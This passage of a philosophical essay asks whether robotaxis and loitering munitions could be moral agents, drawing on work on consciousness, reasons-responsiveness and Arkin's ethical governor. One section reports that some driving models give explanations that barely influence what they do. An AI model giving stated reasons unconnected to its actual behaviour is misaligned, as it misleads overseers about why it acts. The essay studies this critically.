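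Dennett replies to this in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) with a thought experiment. Someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century decides to hibernate and builds a robot to protect the capsule for 400 years. Since the builder can't foresee every danger, the builder lets the robot form its own plans. All its goals ultimately derive from the builder's. But biologists can describe people as survival machines that evolved to preserve their genes, and nobody infers that our goals aren't our own. Dennett argues that the origin of the robot's goals shouldn't disqualify it either.

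Dennett's story shows that a machine could have goals of its own even though somebody designed it, but not that a robotaxi has any. His robot has to decide for centuries what protecting the capsule requires while its owner sleeps, whereas a robotaxi's passenger can change the destination halfway and the car will go there. List considers a similar objection from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks we should see such machines as taking part in collaborations that people start and supervise. List replies that a self-driving car that does nothing until someone gives it a destination may still make choices during the journey, much as a hibernating animal is an agent when it wakes up. But the animal wakes up with its own needs, while a robotaxi that finishes a trip has no reason to go anywhere until its software or a customer supplies one.

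List's best example of a machine with more initiative is an imaginary military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. That flexibility would give it a stronger claim to intentions of its own than a Harpy has, because the people who sent it could not say beforehand what it would attack. If it fired on a fishing boat after wrongly concluding that the boat was about to attack, we would have good reason to say that it meant to hit the boat, but we would not yet know whether it could understand that killing the crew was wrong.

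## Does moral agency require understanding or consciousness?

Even if the coast-watching drone did mean to hit the fishing boat, many philosophers would deny that it was a moral agent, because it could not understand why killing the crew was wrong. Some of them think only a conscious being could understand this. This demanding view of moral agency is roughly the opposite of mindless morality.

Some defenders of the demanding view require consciousness, others require intentions that do not come from a designer, and others require the agent to act for the right reasons. It matters which requirement is sound, because a more capable machine might meet one but not another.

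### Free choice and deliberation

Himma thinks the two capacities a moral agent needs, free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, both presuppose consciousness. An agent that chooses freely must at least be the direct cause of what it does. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, and the man hits a bystander, he has not freely chosen to do so. Free choice also involves deliberating about reasons, and knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts. If only conscious beings can deliberate and understand, then a machine must be conscious to be a moral agent.

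The premise that only conscious beings can deliberate is doubtful. A planner that compares braking with swerving does something similar to deliberating. Objecting that the planner feels nothing assumes that deliberation needs feeling, which is the question at issue. Praise and punishment work through pride and shame, but that doesn't show that deliberation needs feeling either. If a robotaxi can't feel ashamed, shaming it is pointless, but it might still have weighed its options.

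### Intentions that come from designers

In *Computer systems*, Johnson reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. She takes five conditions from philosophical accounts of action, and behaviour must meet all five before we can morally evaluate it as an action.

1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly.
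3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on a patient, someone who can benefit or suffer harm.

Johnson thinks that computers easily meet the last four conditions. When a robotaxi stops for a child, the planner's output makes the brakes close, the car stops, and the child escapes injury. But computers have no mental states. Even if we called some of their states mental, she argues, they would have no intendings to act, because these arise from an agent's freedom to choose how to behave. People have that freedom, but a computer behaves from necessity once people have built and deployed it.

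Johnson still thinks computers have a moral character, and she calls them "moral entities" because people design their behaviour. A Harop behaves from necessity, as a falling rock does, but it dives at the target its operator selects because its designers built it to. When someone acts with a computer, she thinks we should evaluate the designer, the artifact and the user together. She also holds that a description is irrelevant to moral agency if it separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. This would rule out the hospital camera in Floridi and Sanders's thought experiment.

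Johnson's approach suits the school bus cases, where an investigator would want to look at the software, the engineers who wrote the feature for priority vehicles, and the staff who advised the cars. It is less convincing as a claim about every future machine. Johnson says that computers will still be products of human behaviour and decisions, however independently they come to behave. But children are too, to some extent, and Dennett's story of the robot that guards its sleeping owner suggests that a goal can start with a builder and become the machine's own.

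### Doing the right thing for no reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One is that nobody could write morality down as a set of rules that a person with no moral education could apply correctly in every situation. Applying morality takes judgement, which they think a machine cannot have. For example, a munition might have a rule against attacking anyone who raises both hands, but a wounded soldier trying to surrender may be able to raise only one. This objection is weaker against systems that learn from examples, since nobody has to write rules for them.

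Their other objection would apply even to a weapon that always struck the right target. Purves and colleagues describe a sociopathic soldier, who does not regard the harm he causes as a reason against causing it, and a racist soldier, who fights in a just war because it lets him kill people he hates. Both might obey the laws of war perfectly, yet we would be uneasy about sending either to fight. On this view, acting for a reason requires something like a belief that the reason counts in favour of the act, or at least having the reason in mind. Purves and colleagues think machines can do neither, so they compare autonomous weapons to the sociopathic soldier.

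Purves and colleagues don't regard this as decisive, since a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do might still be worth using. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, even though it would spare many civilians. Unlike the ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons.

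The word "choose" is a problem here. If a loitering munition can't act for reasons at all, it seems more like an artillery shell than a bad soldier. The people who launched it do have reasons, possibly good ones. The objection works better as a claim about people, namely that somebody ought to decide, for good reasons, whether to kill a particular person, and that an autonomous weapon may leave nobody making that decision.

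### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one, but has no experiences. It would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise, but never feel guilt or sympathy. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent. She considers algorithms zombies of a limited kind, because they match us only in certain tasks.

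Véliz's argument depends on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Moral agents are accountable, so they must be able to recognise other people's moral claims, including the claim not to be harmed, and guide their actions by them. She argues that nobody can understand this claim about harm without knowing what pain is like, and that only sentient beings know this. An agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but it must have felt some pain.

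Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says that the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because the robot neither cares about aching arms nor knows what they feel like. Similarly, a self-driving car can't refuse to take its owner to work because it wants to see the countryside, and a killer robot can't reflect on what it does and become a pacifist. She argues that such machines don't merely lack the skills to do anything else, because a chess program with a moral objection to chess could at least shut itself off in protest.

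These examples show that today's machines can't reconsider their purposes, but not that a lack of sentience prevents them from doing so. A zombie behaves just as we do, so some zombies would become pacifists. Another of Véliz's examples is a better test. A woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain.

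### Action, concepts and reasons without experience

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a robot could in principle be a moral agent without being conscious. In her view, a moral agent needs four capacities, and none of them depends on phenomenal consciousness.

She does think a moral agent needs "access consciousness", which means that information in one part of its mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie has access consciousness. It feels no pain, but it pulls its hand off a hot stove and remembers to avoid the stove next time.

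The first capacity is action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Someone may pack her passport for Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, even though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Desires are harder, because wanting something often involves a feeling. Semler points out that a person can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular, and that many philosophers define a desire by how it works with beliefs to produce action. If getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure is an effect of satisfying the desire, not part of the desire itself.

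The second capacity is having moral concepts, such as wrongness. Toddlers act but don't yet have these concepts. Semler concedes that a robot that felt nothing would lack part of the concept of pain, but we also think about pain from the outside whenever we think about someone else's. The robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

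The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees and compares moral concepts to colours. A blind person with a device that identifies the light frequencies of whatever she touches could learn many facts about red, but would not grasp why certain colours seem calming, because this depends on how they look. He thinks someone without moral emotions would similarly fail to grasp what "wrong" means. Semler replies that this sets the bar too high, since the blind person still has the concept of red even if she misses some of its connections.

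The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons, which Semler divides into three parts. Suppose a man can take a short route home that will injure a bystander, or a longer one that will injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the short route, and be able to change his plans because of it. Véliz thinks an agent can do this only if it feels the pull of the reason. Semler agrees that people often feel this pull, but points out that feelings can mislead us. Arkin, for example, has argued that unmanned weapons could behave more ethically than soldiers because they have no fear or frustration. Semler thinks that if we learned that someone had made flexible and sensible moral decisions without any influence from feelings, we would not conclude that she had ignored moral reasons.

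She gives a similar reply to the claim that morality does not reduce to rules. Even if this is true, she argues, it is a problem with how people program machines, and a machine without experiences could still deliberate in some other way.

### Why understanding differs from correct output

The fourth capacity, moral understanding, is the hardest to show in a machine. Suppose a human driver and a robotaxi both stop for a child in the road. Stopping is correct in both cases and keeps the child equally safe. The driver stops because the child could be hurt, while the robotaxi stops because its planner selects the path with the lowest score, and the path straight ahead scores high.

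Semler explains the difference using the abilities that the philosopher Alison Hills says are needed to understand why something is true. The driver's conclusion is that driving on would be wrong, and her reason is that the child could be hurt. The table groups Hills's six abilities into four and compares the driver with a car whose planner uses only scores.

| Ability | The driver | The car |
|---|---|---|
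| Follow someone else's explanation | An instructor tells her that children chase balls, and she sees why she should slow down when a ball rolls into the road | Engineers can add a rule about balls, but can't explain it to the car |
| Explain the conclusion in her own words | "I could have killed him" | It can record the scores, but not why an injury should raise them |
| Reach the right conclusion from the reason, including in similar cases | She stops for a boy on a scooter, and she avoids soaking him by driving through a puddle | It stops for the scooter if it predicts a collision, but the puddle doesn't affect the score |
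| Find the reason when given the conclusion, including in similar cases | Told that she must not pass a stopped school bus, she works out that children may be crossing | It can store the rule without its purpose |

The car can generalise enough to stop for a child it has never detected before, wearing clothes that appear nowhere in its training data. But it generalises only within what the score measures, whereas the driver can apply her concern for the child to things that no engineer thought to include in the score.

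Véliz makes a similar point about proxies. A programmer who wanted a robot to avoid causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry. This would work until the robot had to vaccinate a child. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the robot would still be following a proxy and would go wrong in the next case nobody foresaw. A collision score is a much better proxy than tears, which is why robotaxis do so well in ordinary traffic, but the feature that led Waymo's cars to drive past school buses was a worse one.

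People use proxies too. An experienced driver stops at a red light out of habit, without thinking about anyone's safety. But if a police officer waved her through, or an ambulance came up behind her, she could think about what the light is for. Semler asks whether an agent has the capacity to understand, and people keep this capacity even when they act without using it.

### Can a being that has never felt pain know why it matters?

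Semler says that none of the abilities on Hills's list requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason. This step in her argument is the most open to dispute, and she admits that it is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

One objection is that understanding requires empathy. Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is accurately representing what someone else feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy but poor at affective empathy, and some philosophers infer that moral agency requires affective empathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that their problem may be poor rational self-control.

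She also argues that our own feelings contribute less to moral understanding than we suppose. People who have been sad should not assume that they understand depression. A person who has never been a refugee can still understand that being one matters morally. We know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like.

But everyone in these examples has felt something. The first example shows that ordinary sadness is not enough to understand depression, but not that a person could understand depression without ever having felt bad. Similarly, we know what it is like to be in pain, even though we may not know what it is like for an octopus. Véliz requires only that a moral agent has felt something, so the examples don't refute her.

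A thermostat helps show what the robot might be missing. Suppose it is set to 20°C on a winter night, but an open window keeps the room colder than that for eight hours. In a loose sense of "goal", the thermostat's goal has been frustrated all that time, but nothing bad has happened to it. A person in agony for eight hours also has a frustrated goal, to be rid of the pain, and this is terrible. We can explain the difference by saying that agony feels awful. The robot could repeat this explanation, but it couldn't know from its own experience how agony feels.

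Semler has a good response to this. If a zombie hurts someone, knows that it was wrong, explains why, and offers compensation, it seems strange to excuse the zombie just because it doesn't know how being hurt feels. She also wants her opponents to explain why a little experience of pain would help someone understand morality in general. This is a fair demand, because much of morality has no close connection with pain. For example, it is hard to see how having felt pain helps anyone understand why it is wrong to rig an election.

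Philosophers also disagree about whether moral motivation requires feeling. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that it does, because beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. Semler replies that a robot without feelings could still have a desire that others do well, if a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Such a robot might even be less selfish than we are, since it would not enjoy satisfying its own desires.

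Semler claims that she has at least shifted the burden of proof. This seems right, because her opponents have not explained exactly what experience adds. But she has not shown that nothing is missing without it, especially where the wrong consists in making someone suffer. The dispute is therefore open for a robot that could do everything else on Hills's list.

### The moral decision machine

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a machine that copies people's moral decisions. In the distant future, computer scientists build a database of moral decisions that people have made over hundreds of years, along with the facts of each case. When the "Moral Decision Machine" encounters a new situation, it gathers the facts, finds a past case that matches in the relevant respects, and does what the person did. If the situation changes, it searches again. When negotiating with a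 hostage-taker, it might begin patiently because a cautious negotiator did so in the closest matching case. If this failed, it might prepare to storm the building because the best match was now a case handled by a more aggressive negotiator.

Gudmunsen argues that this machine would respond adequately to moral reasons, if a little erratically, because moral reasons depend on the facts of a situation and the machine responds to those facts as human beings did. Nobody has to write down any moral rules, so the machine would also avoid the first objection that Purves and colleagues raise. But he denies that it is a moral agent, because it depends on moral deference, which means treating someone else's moral judgement as settling the matter.

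Relying on other people is usually harmless, as when we ask a stranger the way to the station, but Hills describes a case where it seems wrong. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. According to Hills, the problem is that Eleanor doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. She might not realise, for example, that the same reasons apply to chicken. Other philosophers think the problem is that the belief doesn't express Eleanor's own values, or that it is very hard to know whose moral judgement to trust.

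Gudmunsen thinks the machine cannot be responsible because it has no values of its own, and so is not autonomous in the philosophical sense. He takes its adequate responses as a sign that it has some understanding. This is hard to accept, since he also says the machine might be unable to express, identify or understand the reasons it responds to. If someone asked why it was storming the building, it could at best repeat what an earlier negotiator had said. It resembles Block's conversation machine, in that all the moral judgement belongs to the people recorded in the database.

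Driving models that learn from recordings of human drivers have a similar problem. If such a model leaves plenty of room for cyclists, it is because the drivers did. Some drivers may have cared about the cyclists and others about damaging their cars, and the recordings don't show which. Unlike Gudmunsen's machine, the model doesn't look up a match, so it can cope with a street that none of the drivers saw. But it can't judge whether they drove too fast near schools. Children also begin by copying adults, and hardly anyone objects to a child's accepting what her parents say about right and wrong, but she can later conclude that they were mistaken.

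A robotaxi sometimes defers to humans on questions of fact rather than morality. When the Waymo car in Austin sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus had active signals, the query was factual, like a person's request for directions. Engineers had already decided the moral question of what the car should do near a bus with active signals.

### The four capacities in a robotaxi and a loitering munition

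If Semler is right, a robotaxi's lack of conscious experience does not by itself rule out moral agency. But both a robotaxi and a munition would still need all four capacities to be moral agents.

| Capacity | Robotaxi | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Doubtful: it selects paths that lead to a destination, but we can often explain this without beliefs or desires | More doubtful: a Harpy dives at any signal that matches its list |
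| Moral concepts | No: it has categories such as "pedestrian" and "school bus", but none such as "wrong" or "unfair" | No: it has categories such as "tank" or "radar" |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | In part: it detects people and changes its path to avoid them, but only as the score or training dictates | Hardly at all: it detects what would make something a target, but seldom what would make the strike wrong |
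| Moral understanding | No | No |

The robotaxi does best on responsiveness to reasons. It detects a child and adjusts its path, and it would have driven on if the road had been empty. Its behavior resembles that of the man who takes the longer route home to spare a bystander. But he avoids the short route because an injury to someone matters, whereas nothing in the formula NVIDIA used to train Alpamayo-R1 treats a child as morally different from a lamp post.

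Engineers could write a formula that gives injuries to people a much larger weight than damage to objects. The car would then treat people differently from objects, and would drive better, but a larger weight is not a moral concept. To have the concept of a wrong, the car would need to apply it to things other than collisions, such as lying to a passenger or breaking a promise to collect someone. Semler also suggests that a being with concepts must be able to recombine them. Anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. A robotaxi can do something similar with positions, since it can represent a cyclist on the left and a van on the right, or the reverse. It can't do this with wrongness, because it has no concept of wrongness to recombine.

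A munition is further from meeting the requirements. A soldier watching a tank might notice that the crew have climbed out and are waving a shirt, and treat this as a reason not to fire. Recognition software that detects only vehicle types will report a tank whether or not the crew are surrendering. Engineers could train it to detect people who seem to be surrendering and call off the attack. This would be well worth doing, and the munition would then act as a moral reason requires in one more kind of situation, but it still would not understand why killing someone who has surrendered is wrong.

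In her thesis, Semler reaches a similar verdict about systems with much wider abilities, namely large language models and systems that learn by trial and error. She concludes that current ones have no mental states, and so don't act intentionally, and that they show only a minimal level of the competence moral agency requires. This rules them out even as deontic agents, which can act wrongly without being to blame. Someone could therefore reject Himma's and Véliz's claims about consciousness and still agree with them that current robotaxis are not moral agents.

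### Does it help if the car gives its reasons?

A driving model that outputs "stopping because a child could run out" seems to have something that a planner with scores lacks. It has put the driver's reason into words, and explaining a conclusion in words is one of the abilities on Hills's list. With some prompting, a language model could probably produce text that satisfied most of the list, such as an explanation of why passing a school bus is dangerous and why the same goes for an ice-cream van.

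A vehicle's explanation for stopping can show that it understands why it should stop only if the explanation helps cause it to stop. In AutoVLA and ORION, two of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested in 2026, the meaning of the explanation had very little effect on the planned path. These models resemble a driver who almost entirely ignores a passenger's sensible explanations of each manoeuvre. Even if the passenger understood a good deal about road safety, this would not show that the driver did.

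The meaning of the text had more influence on Alpamayo-1.5. This is some evidence of a link between stated reasons and driving, but it isn't yet evidence of moral understanding. If a car stopped whenever someone typed "child ahead", its path would also depend on the meaning of a sentence. The model's developers also trained its predecessor on explanations written by people and other AI models, so when the model gives a child's safety as its reason, it may be repeating what others said in similar scenes. The model is therefore in Eleanor's position at best.

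Demanding that a stated reason always cause the action would be unfair, because people don't meet that standard. A driver who brakes for a child usually starts braking before she puts anything into words, and people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. But we have evidence of the driver's understanding beyond the reason she gives. She is shaken afterwards, drives past the same school more slowly the next day, and accepts that she should have been looking at the pavement instead of her phone.

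Researchers could look for similar evidence in a driving model by giving it a moral reason that its training didn't cover. They might tell it that the people waiting at a crossing are deaf, and see whether it takes into account that they can't hear a horn, both in the path it plans and in the text it writes. They could then tell it that a blind man is crossing and see whether it makes a different allowance for him. A model that did this reliably in many unfamiliar cases would have part of what Hills describes. The test doesn't require knowing whether the model feels anything, so even those who agree with Véliz about pain could use it to rule machines out.

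## Must a moral agent have general capacities?

General capacities are abilities to learn, reason and act across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. One reason to think a moral agent needs them is that moral reasons can come from almost anywhere. A delivery driver may have to take account of a crying child, a smell of gas or a promise she made last week, and nobody could list all such facts in advance. A driving model could make sensible allowances for every deaf or blind pedestrian and still drive past someone bleeding to death on the pavement.

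The argument from narrowness concludes that a narrow system is not a moral agent. Such a system detects only the kinds of fact that its task requires, so it will miss some facts that count morally against what it is doing. According to the argument, an agent can't fairly be held responsible for an act if it had no way of recognising the reason against it.

This conclusion is stronger than the premises, which show only that a narrow system can't be responsible for some of its acts. People have blind spots too, and we don't infer that they are never responsible for anything. How much a moral agent can miss depends on how responsive to reasons it has to be.

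### Recognising a reason and acting on it

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) give the best-known answer, which is that responsibility requires "guidance control". An agent has guidance control of an action if the mechanism that actually produces the action, such as deliberation, is the agent's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. The agent need not have been able to act differently in exactly the same circumstances, so a deterministic machine could in principle qualify.

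Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out what "moderately responsive" means. It has two parts.

- Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and it must be *regular*. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to act differently, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
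- Reactivity is the ability to turn a recognised reason into action, and it can be *weak*. There need be only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and does so for that reason.

Suppose a woman buys a concert ticket for $50. If she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a reason not to buy it, she is somewhat receptive to reasons. But if she would not have recognised $6 million as too much, her pattern of recognition makes no sense, and we should doubt that she is responsible for the purchase.

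Fischer and Ravizza require much less reactivity because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Many critics reject this claim. The philosopher Michael McKenna would require the agent to react in more than one situation, and *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues for a more demanding standard.

A thermostat fails the test because it recognises no moral reasons. A robotaxi probably doesn't either, since it has no concept of wrongness. But if detecting a pedestrian and ranking a path lower counted as recognising a reason, the robotaxi would do quite well on the test. It stops for a child, a cyclist and a man on crutches, which is an easy pattern to understand, and its braking shows that it can react to such reasons.

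The school bus recall does not fit this pattern. Cars that would brake for a child in the road drove past the flashing lights that warn of children crossing, which is rather like refusing to pay $5 million and then paying $6 million. An engineer can attribute this to the feature for priority vehicles. But Fischer and Ravizza require the pattern to make sense to someone who understands the agent's values and beliefs, and the engineer's explanation includes neither.

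### Blindness to one kind of reason

Todd and Tognazzini argue that even an agent who meets both conditions may not be responsible. Their example is Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognise this about yours. He is regularly receptive, since the definition allows for some mistakes, and he is reactive, since he holds back from slapping someone else. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, he is therefore responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen what was wrong with it.

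They could reply that Tony's pattern is too odd to count as regular. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he knows that her pain matters.

Todd and Tognazzini conclude that a responsible agent must also be receptive to the *actual* reason, meaning that there is a possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present, and the agent recognises it. One might object that nobody could recognise one person's pain as a reason and not another's, since someone who sees why he should keep a promise to Jim can surely see why he should keep one to Jill. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible, but reply that Tony could instead be blind to everyone's pain while recognising every other kind of reason, and the problem would return.

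A narrow machine resembles the Tony who is blind to all pain, except that it misses most kinds of reason, not just one. The company could retrain the machine to detect what it missed, but retraining would arguably give it a different mechanism. The amendment also requires us to judge a machine act by act. A robotaxi might be responsible for an act only when the reason against that act is of a kind it detects.

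### An injured man and an empty seat

Suppose a robotaxi is taking one passenger to the airport at night. On a quiet road it passes a man who has fallen off his bicycle and is bleeding heavily from the leg. He has no phone. The nearest hospital is five minutes away, and the seat beside the passenger is empty.

The car can probably represent the man as a person at the roadside and the bicycle as an obstacle, and it may have a sensor that shows which seats are free. But nothing in its software connects a free seat with the man's leg. By its planner's standard, the correct response is to slow down and leave him plenty of room, which the car does perfectly.

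The car lacks receptivity, though it could do most of what the man needs. It can stop, unlock its doors, contact remote staff and change its destination.

We would expect a human taxi driver to notice that a cyclist was bleeding and to realise that the empty seat, the passenger's phone and the nearby hospital had become relevant. She would not need a rule about bleeding cyclists to consider whether to move him, and she might decide not to because an ambulance crew could do it more safely. We would blame her severely if she ignored him because she was enjoying the radio.

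On Todd and Tognazzini's amended account, the car is not responsible for leaving the man there, because the same software would never register his need as a reason to stop. The car could still be responsible for running him over, because the software does register people in the car's path.

Engineers could program a vehicle to leave its assigned task to help someone. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested this with a simulated rescue vehicle on a grid. A user sends it to collect a particular victim, John, but it may come across others on the way. Each victim dies after a deadline, and some squares are hazardous. The vehicle can carry two people.

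They compared five designs. The "amoral" design goes straight to John through the hazards, while the "deontic" design also sticks to its task but avoids hazards where it can. The "utilitarian" design makes detours for other victims whenever this raises a score, and a fourth makes the same detours but also avoids hazards. The "dutiful" design does both but makes a detour only if it can still reach John in time.

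The utilitarian score gives 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board. It subtracts 100 for each death, plus amounts for hazards and time. Suppose another victim, Sheila, is eight time steps away by a safe route. Picking her up would add 50 points and subtract 8 for time, a net gain of 42, so the vehicle turns towards her. It projects the score only up to the moment it picks her up, so it doesn't count the 100-point penalty if the delay means that John dies soon afterwards. In the tests, the dutiful design completed its assigned task at a high rate and still rescued others.

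The dutiful rule is reasonable when the assignment is to save a life, but it would be a bad rule for a taxi. A dutiful robotaxi would help the bleeding man only if its passenger could still catch the flight. A human driver can see that a promise to reach the airport matters less than a promise to save John, because she knows what each promise is for. The simulated vehicle's designers also had to give it the category of "victim", and it can abandon its task only for the kinds of reasons they foresaw.

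### A surrender that nobody trained for

The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered. Suppose engineers have therefore trained a loitering munition to break off its attack if it detects raised hands or a white flag. It finds a tank whose crew have heard it overhead and surrender in a way unlike anything in its training data. They turn the gun to face backwards, climb out, pile their rifles at a distance and sit down in a row with their boots off.

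The munition can represent a tank and perhaps several people near it, and it can register that there are no raised hands and no flag. It could spare the crew by continuing to circle or by breaking off. But it dives because its software detects a valid target and no sign of surrender.

We would expect a soldier watching the same video to notice that people without boots or rifles are not preparing to fight or run. Even if she had never seen anyone surrender this way, she could work this out by asking herself what the crew were trying to tell her. She might suspect a trick, but she would at least consider whether the surrender was real before attacking.

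The munition's designers did include the right kind of reason, so its failure is more revealing than the robotaxi's. Someone who recognises that a promise to Jim is binding should be able to recognise that a promise to Jill is too. Similarly, if the munition had recognised surrender as a reason not to attack, it should have had some ability to recognise surrender in another form. Its failure suggests that even in the familiar cases it was only detecting raised arms, which usually accompany surrender.

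People misread unfamiliar gestures too, and soldiers have no doubt killed people who were trying to surrender. But a person who doesn't understand what she is seeing can be puzzled and wait. Engineers could imitate this by making the munition break off its attack whenever a scene differs greatly from its training data. This would probably save lives, but the munition would also break off when the only unusual thing in the scene was the snow.

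### Children, teenagers and specialists

The opposing view is that moral agency comes in degrees, or applies only in some domains. If so, a robotaxi might have it to a small degree, or only in traffic.

In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 University of Michigan working paper updated in 2026, Chai and Railton describe agency in general in terms of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, making decisions, planning and monitoring oneself, learning, and doing all this without outside control. Each comes in degrees, so every agent has its own "agential profile". A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both have low profiles. Chai and Railton also distinguish specialist agents, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, from generalists that can adapt to many tasks.

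Responsibility seems to vary as well. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) extends Fischer and Ravizza's account to explain how. Marcia and Thomas each break a promise to collect a friend from the airport. Marcia is depressed and doesn't get off the couch, while Thomas would rather watch a film. Either would go for a million dollars, so both are weakly reactive. But a slightly duller film might have been enough to move Thomas, whereas only something drastic would have moved Marcia, so he is more to blame.

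Receptivity also varies from person to person. In one example, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop. Both would have held back if they had noticed the security cameras, so they seem about equally reactive. Alexandra is less responsible mainly because a teenager is less able to appreciate moral reasons. Coates and Swenson add that people can be more receptive in one domain than another. A wine expert notices reasons for choosing a bottle that most of us miss, and a man raised without much emphasis on manners may overlook reasons of etiquette.

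A defender of the robotaxi could compare it to the wine expert, since it may well detect a cyclist whom any human driver would miss. But Coates and Swenson are describing differences among people who already meet a minimum standard of responsiveness. Even the man with poor manners is receptive to reasons in general. Unlike a robotaxi, a human specialist also has general abilities, which she keeps while she works. A surgeon who smells smoke during an operation, for example, will do something about it.

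Children are an even less helpful comparison for the robotaxi, because its abilities are strong but narrow. A four-year-old's judgement is unreliable on nearly every subject, but she can respond to many kinds of reason, including a friend's tears, a broken promise and an unfair share of cake. Chai and Railton report that from the age of three or four, children across a range of cultures start to resist adult requests they see as harmful or unfair.

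Chai and Railton also think that moral development is closely tied to other abilities, such as seeing a situation from several perspectives, predicting the results of actions and planning with other people. They suggest that we can think of human moral capacities as part of our general problem-solving skills. Their paper therefore supports the view that agency comes in degrees, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a machine could have moral capacities without general ones.

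Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, are stricter about agency but also allow for degrees. They define basic agency as goal-directed behaviour that responds to the environment, which even bacteria show. Autonomous agency adds the ability to set one's own goals, choose among worthwhile options and reflect critically on one's values. Their account of moral agency starts from Himma's. They think current AI systems lack even basic agency, because these systems only pursue objectives that people have fixed in advance. Chai and Railton, by contrast, see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner is an agent.

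Formosa and colleagues allow that future machines could have limited moral agency, even without consciousness. They imagine a toaster that turns on a warning light because it has deliberated about its duty to warn people that it is hot. The toaster still would not qualify, because all it can do is make toast and switch a light on or off. They place moral agency on a continuum, but only a system that could deliberate about a sufficiently varied range of new cases might be on it at all. A robotaxi meets new situations every day, but nearly all of them raise the same question of how to avoid hitting something.

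Someone could still argue that a robotaxi is a moral agent *in traffic*. This fits the amended account, on which a car could be held responsible for a collision and excused for ignoring the injured man. But how a car should drive can depend on things outside traffic. Braking hard for a pigeon is a minor misjudgement when the passenger is reading, and a serious one when she is trying to keep pressure on someone's wound. A machine that can't register the wound will sometimes miss the most important consideration in how it should drive.

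Children and teenagers can be partly responsible, so a moral agent doesn't need an adult's full range of abilities. But it does seem to need some ability to recognise kinds of reasons that nobody prepared it for.

### Adding moral rules to a narrow machine

Engineers could try to make up for narrowness by adding a moral component. The best-known early design is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin developed in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He took the name from the governor on a steam engine, which stops the engine from running too fast.

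The governor comes between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that carries it out. It stores prohibitions and obligations that people have drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It permits an attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches the available weapons and ways of using them for a combination whose expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the military importance of the target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

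Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in computer simulations. In one scenario, based on a real incident in Afghanistan, a drone found enemy fighters in a cemetery, and the governor blocked an attack because cemeteries were off limits. The simulations showed that the governor's logic worked when it was given the facts, but not that a drone could establish those facts on a battlefield.

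The governor withholds fire unless firing is both obligatory and not prohibited, which is a good safeguard. But it would not save the tank crew, because the governor relies on other software for its facts. A rule against attacking people who have surrendered applies only if that software reports a surrender, and the recognition software reports only a tank.

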